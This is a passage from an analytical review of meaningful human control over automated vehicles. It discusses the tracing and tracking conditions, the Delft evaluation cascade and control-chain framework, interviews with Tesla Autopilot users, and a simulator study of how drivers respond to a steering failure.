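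3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Properties 3 and 4 are the most relevant to tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, which its manufacturer emphasises in its advertising. The driver must still supervise constantly and take over when the car shows a message and sounds a loud signal. She doesn't have to keep her hands on the wheel, and the car does not check whether she is alert.

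By the standard of property 3, this driver has too much responsibility. She has the authority to take over, but after an hour of idleness she may lack the ability. The manufacturer has too little responsibility if it leaves everything to her, since it could monitor her attention or change its advertisements. The moral crumple zone and the manufacturer's disclaimer thus involve the same mismatch between responsibility and control.

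A manufacturer could correct the mismatch by making the driver more able or by making her less responsible, and either change would satisfy Property 3. Property 3 alone would even allow an arrangement in which nobody could control the car very well and nobody had much responsibility. Property 4 is needed to exclude this, because it requires a link to somebody who is aware of being responsible.

Making drivers more able is hard. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who objected to how driver-assistance features were reaching the market. They thought nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that drivers understood these features. Some doubted that drivers could learn the necessary skills at all, and thought that responsibility should not yet lie with drivers. The group did not want monitoring to become a key part of driving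 or driver training, because it takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has.

### The evaluation cascade

Calvert and colleagues in the Delft project also devised a way to score tracing, called the "evaluation cascade". Assessors rate each potential agent from 0 to 5 on four aspects and keep the best score that any agent achieves on each aspect. The result is the lowest of these four scores.

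Calvert and colleagues tried this on a car that either a person or software can drive:

| Aspect | Best score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control of the vehicle | 5 | 5 |
| B. Involvement of a human agent | 4 | 4 |
| C. That agent's ability to understand and use the system | 2 | 2 |
| D. That agent's understanding of their own moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car therefore scored 2 out of 5 for tracing. It was easy to establish that something was operating the car and that people were involved, but the car scored low on the aspects that define tracing.

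Taking the lowest score has an advantage over the weighted sum, because a strength in one aspect can't make up for a weakness in another. Assessors also only have to put the scores in order, without claiming that a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 4 to 5, though their ratings are still subjective.

The order of the steps creates a problem that Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the car and 1 for recognising her responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The best score for each aspect is 5, so if the other aspects, A and B, also score 5, the result is a perfect 5 even though neither person has both qualities. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the failure of tracing in dual-mode cars in the same way. Assessors could avoid this problem by taking the lower of each person's two scores and then picking the person with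 the highest result. In this example, the score for these two aspects would be 1.

The cascade can overstate tracing in this way, but it can't understate it, because no one person's lower score can exceed the lower of the two best scores. The dual-mode car's 2 out of 5 is therefore, if anything, too high. A score of 5 would need to be checked for the same overstatement.

### Mapping the chain of control

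Assessors can only score the agents they have thought of. Calvert offers a way to identify relevant agents in his 2025 framework for autonomous systems in general. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. These include tracking, tracing, broad stakeholder involvement, clear roles for people and machines that share control, and redundancy, which he says the theory lacked.

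The framework places the vehicle and its user at the centre. Around them are remote supervisors, designers and manufacturers, those who train users, other people and objects in the surroundings, regulators, government and society. Applying it to a particular system takes five parts:

1. Identify the sub-systems and how close each is to the operation of the vehicle.
2. For those close to it, ask who or what can control the vehicle and how they could improve.
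3. For those further away, ask who can influence its design or use, and how they could change it after an evaluation.
4. For tracing, follow the chain of control from each agent to the vehicle, check the agent's knowledge and ability, and look for backups in case the agent fails.
5. For tracking, establish how the vehicle will respond to human reasons and who helps to define them.

Part 4 would expose the problem with the car whose cameras fail in low sun, because an assessor would find the supplier's engineers, ask what they know, and discover that the chain between them and the driver is broken. Calvert suggests that assessors could support such checks with formal certification, such as training or licensing. A backup could also keep a car safe when one person in the chain fails, which is the kind of protection that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument supports.

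The framework has no scale or pass mark, so an engineer could fill in every box and still not know whether the car has enough human control. Calvert presents it as a generic starting point that each field must make more specific. He finds tracking harder to capture than tracing, because the relevant reasons must be defined and validated for each system. The weighted score could supply some of the missing detail for tracking, and the framework could help designers notice people they had left off the list of agents.

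### What Tesla drivers described

Researchers have begun to ask whether real systems satisfy the two conditions. The largest body of evidence is a set of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, 99 of which the researchers used. They recruited participants mainly through Tesla groups on social media and interviewed them over Zoom for an average of 78 minutes. Tesla had given drivers access to the Beta partly on the basis of their safety scores, and had warned them that the Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

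Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked only at tracking. They used a keyword search to find passages in which drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to expect. Added up over the four tasks, their counts are:

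| How the driver felt | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

The method partly explains this striking pattern. The researchers used the same passage to judge both whether a driver felt safe and whether the car had tracked his reasons, and a driver who says the braking felt unsafe has almost certainly also said he didn't want it. The 13 passages in which drivers felt safe although the car had not tracked their reasons are more informative. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Their sense of safety came from their own readiness to act, so it is poor evidence that the car was responding to them.

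One of the 13 also shows how hard tracking is to judge. A driver was impressed that Autopilot kept moving into lanes that did not look faster but turned out, ten seconds later, to be faster. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, presumably because the car did something unexpected. But if the driver wanted to arrive sooner, the lane changes served that reason well.

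In his dissertation, Suryana also uses the same interviews to assess tracing. He takes three criteria from Tesla's instructions to drivers: knowledge (staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel), capability (being able to take corrective action) and moral awareness (maintaining responsibility for the car's operation). He concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. Drivers knew they were formally responsible, but trust in the car made them complacent, and they did not consistently follow the safety instructions. How well they met the criteria also depended on their confidence and whether they used Autopilot or the Beta.

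Suryana acknowledges that this overall verdict was predictable, since Tesla assigns all formal responsibility to drivers while keeping the software's reasoning opaque. He thinks the study's value lies in showing how tracing fails. The evidence is useful on that point, particularly because Tesla had selected these drivers partly for their safety. If even they became complacent, there is little reason to expect better of drivers in general.

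The study's criteria are weaker than its finding. Keeping both hands on the wheel shows that a driver is following instructions, but a driver could do it for an entire journey without learning that the car might miss a crossing lorry. Suryana also assesses the driver because Tesla's guidelines name the driver as the accountable person. The study therefore starts from the allocation of responsibility that the idea of the moral crumple zone calls into question. It can show that drivers are poorly placed to bear this responsibility, but not whether anyone at Tesla satisfies the tracing condition.

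### Steering towards a motorcyclist

Interviews depend on what drivers remember and choose to mention. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026 and also the seventh chapter of Suryana's dissertation, reports a driving-simulator study by researchers at Delft. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled only the steering, with the car's speed fixed at 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-way rural road with oncoming traffic.

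After one manual drive, each participant completed four drives in each of two automated modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the driver takes all authority from the software by pushing firmly enough, and keeps it until they relax. In every automated drive, the software failed without alerting the driver and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to prevent a crash. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail and that they would need to intervene.

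Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, pushed less hard, kept a longer time to collision and intervened more often. The researchers had predicted these four differences between the modes, along with four others that did not appear.

After each automated drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between these ratings and what drivers did, and they confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result remains significant after a standard correction for 15 tests.

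Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). That result would not be statistically significant after the correction, and the researchers are unsure how to explain it. It still illustrates a danger they acknowledge, that people can feel in control when they can do little to affect what happens.

The one confirmed relationship also needs careful interpretation. The researchers point out that the software followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone's intentions, yet drivers could still feel more or less understood by it. They suggest that careful tuning of the steering might be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore cheaply improve its ratings without improving tracking.

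Drivers did not reliably feel more responsible when they intervened more often or took the car further from its planned path, although both had been predicted to be signs of responsibility. Ratings of responsibility were relatively high in both modes and did not differ significantly between them. The researchers infer that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel so, even when the system's limits may have compromised their ability to act on that responsibility. Moral awareness is evidently much easier to produce than that ability. A sentence in the instructions may therefore leave a driver ready to take the blame in a moral crumple zone.

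### What behaviour leaves out

Suryana concludes from this work that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. The evidence for the first claim is thin, and consists mainly of the link between conflict at the wheel and feeling misunderstood. The simulator results do not prove the second claim, since a study with 24 drivers and one question about responsibility could easily miss a real relationship.

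The better argument for the second half comes from the meaning of tracing. Two drivers might brake at the same moment and equally hard, one because she knows the software's weakness and accepts that she must compensate for it, the other because she was startled. Only the first satisfies the tracing condition, although both behave the same way. Behaviour can count against a driver, since a sleeping driver cannot supervise a car, but it can't show that an alert driver understands the car or who would answer for a crash. The researchers measured whether drivers were aware of their responsibility, not whether anyone could trace responsibility to them.

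Better tracking may even make tracing harder. The Tesla interviews suggest that drivers relax as they come to trust the car, and some simulator participants felt less responsible on straight roads and in light traffic. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation, which are meant to provoke debate, is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. But making a safe car seem dangerous would be a poor way to achieve human control, and it would lower the driver's score for comfort. It would be better to give more of the responsibility to people who don't have to stay constantly alert, such as the engineers who decide where the car may drive itself.

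The interviews and the simulator study included only drivers, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Drivers can't say whether the car frightened a cyclist, and they can only guess what its designers knew or whether a regulator understood the software it approved. Asking cyclists whether the car frightened them would provide evidence of tracking. For tracing, researchers would need to ask engineers and officials when the car is likely to fail, whether they have the power to stop its use, and whether they accept that they may have to answer for it. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so an engineer whom nobody interviewed might satisfy the condition even if every driver in a study fell short.
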